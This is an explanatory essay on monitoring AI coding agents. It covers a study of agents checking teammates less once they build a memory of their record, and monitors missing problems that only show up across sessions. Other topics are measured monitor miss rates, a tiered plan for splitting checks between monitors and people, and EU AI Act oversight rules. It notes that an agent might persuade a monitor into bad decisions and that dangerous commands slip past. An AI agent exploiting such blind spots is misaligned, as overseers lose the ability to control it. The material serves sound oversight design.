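*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) attributes the decline in human vigilance to attention and physiology, with "no obvious analogue" in a language model that keeps no memory. But people also check less because a system has a good record, and a model used as a monitor could do the same if it remembers that record.

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested this with a survival game for teams of four AI agents. Each agent can solve one part of a password and sees only who has endorsed the other parts. It can spend a coin to check a part for itself. The game eliminates any agent that submits a wrong password, and if no agent submits a password, it eliminates one at random. One teammate followed a script, which let Chen control how reliable it was. Chen compared models that carried a summary from one game to the next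 with the same models with no memory of earlier games.

When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models with memory cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. The other two, both smaller models, changed much less. Checking less made sense in this game because the teammate never failed, and GPT-5.1, which checked least, had the best score in every scenario. A model that did the same as a monitor for rare severe failures would do badly, because a short record without such failures is weak evidence that they won't happen.

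Failures brought some of the checking back, especially when they came close together. When the teammate failed in the first two games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate's answers. When the two failures came in games 1 and 5, the share was 24%, about the same as for the version without memory, even though the second failure was more recent. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. Rare failures usually come far apart, and that pattern drew the smallest share of checks.

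Chen ran only 5 to 10 sequences of games for each condition with memory. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, and the models were teammates rather than safety monitors. The study is therefore a reason to test monitors for complacency, but it doesn't show that they are complacent.

A monitor that starts each session afresh has no earlier record that could make it less vigilant. Anthropic's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. The monitor's flat block rate suggests that a long run of harmless actions within a session doesn't make it less vigilant either.

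However, a monitor without memory can't link an agent's action to something worrying the same agent did yesterday. *The Oversight Gap* includes cases designed so that the problem is visible only when one transcript is compared with another. Monitors given a single transcript scored about 50%, the same as guessing, regardless of the transcript's length. A firm can address this by having one monitor judge each action without memory of earlier ones, while a separate process searches the logs of many sessions for patterns. The second process needs memory, but neither should check an agent less closely because its record is clean.

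Complacency can also return through the engineers who configure the monitor. After months of false alarms and no real catches, they will be tempted to add exceptions or make the monitor less strict, and it will then miss more failures.

### Trust moves to the monitor

Once a firm has a monitor, its engineers need to trust the agent less because they trust the monitor to stop it. Suppose a careful reviewer catches half of an agent's dangerous actions and a new monitor catches 83%. The firm is then better protected than before, even if the reviewer stops reading altogether. But if most of the firm's requests are ambiguous and the monitor catches only 19%, the firm is less protected once the reviewer stops, though it will probably feel safer than before.

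Nothing in daily work would correct this impression, because people see what the monitor blocked but not what it missed.

OpenAI's internal monitoring shows how hard it is to check a monitor from the outside. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, an AI monitor covered tens of millions of the company's internal coding sessions over five months. Staff reviewed about 1,000 conversations that set off moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. None set off the most serious alert. OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately.

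How reassuring that is depends partly on how many reports there were. With five reports, a monitor that catches only 55% of problems would still match all of them about one time in twenty. A bigger weakness is that the comparison covers only problems that an employee noticed, which can make a monitor look better than it is. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers noticed 143 dangerous commands and the monitor blocked 137 of them, a miss rate of 4%, but its miss rate on all the commands was 11%. Anthropic's 52 real cases have the same problem, since they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

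The firm therefore has to test the monitor with planted errors and random audits, just as it tests people. It should also avoid relying only on a closely related model for the auditing. Anthropic's monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one Claude model may share another's blind spots.

### Who should check what

The most dependable protection is to keep an agent away from things it could badly damage. The developer Simon Willison accepts that Anthropic's monitor is better than constant prompts, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Where an agent needs such access, a firm can divide the checking between people and monitors according to how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

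| Type of action | Before it runs | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes and easy to undo, such as editing a disposable copy | Limits on access; no approval | An occasional random audit |
| High stakes but easy to undo, such as a change to a live service with a tested way back | Automated monitor | A person reviews the changes in batches while they can still be undone |
| Low stakes but hard to undo, such as a routine email to one customer | Automated monitor, which asks the user if her intention is unclear | Random audits |
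| High stakes and hard to undo, such as deleting live data that has no backup | Automated monitor on a strict setting, then a person with time to read | An audit of every action |
| Never acceptable, such as sending passwords outside the company | A fixed block that no approval can lift during the session | An investigation of every attempt |

The fourth row is where human reviewers are worth paying for. Anthropic says its monitor is no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and still advises users to review these changes themselves. The fifth row resembles the "hard denies" in Claude Code, which are actions the monitor is designed never to approve.

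This division also leaves people enough time to review properly. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a week and 0.8% of them, or 80, are irreversible, which is the share Anthropic estimated for agents on its API. If 20 of those are high-stakes, a reviewer can spend ten minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. A reviewer who glanced at all 10,000 for five seconds each would need nearly 14 hours and catch very little.

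Twenty reviews a week are too few to maintain reviewers' skills, so the firm should also have them do some of the underlying work without the agent. Like the Polish researchers, the firm can track whether reviewers' performance is declining, here by measuring how many planted errors they catch when the monitor's verdict is hidden. If that number falls, the reviewers have become a weaker backup if the monitor fails.

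### What European law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring or credit decisions. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, people must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, override or reverse it, and intervene. Many coding agents will probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

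Article 14 doesn't apply yet, because an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 (Cooley) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The part of the act that includes Article 14 will apply to standalone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026). Firms must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, according to Data Protection Report.

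The article ties the amount of oversight to a system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use, so a person doesn't have to approve every action. A firm can use an automated monitor to direct people's attention, but the monitor can't replace them, and they must be able to step in. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether anyone can realistically do all this at each decision. A firm that wants to prove its oversight works should record how many planted errors its reviewers catch, because a log of approvals would look the same whether or not reviewers had read anything.
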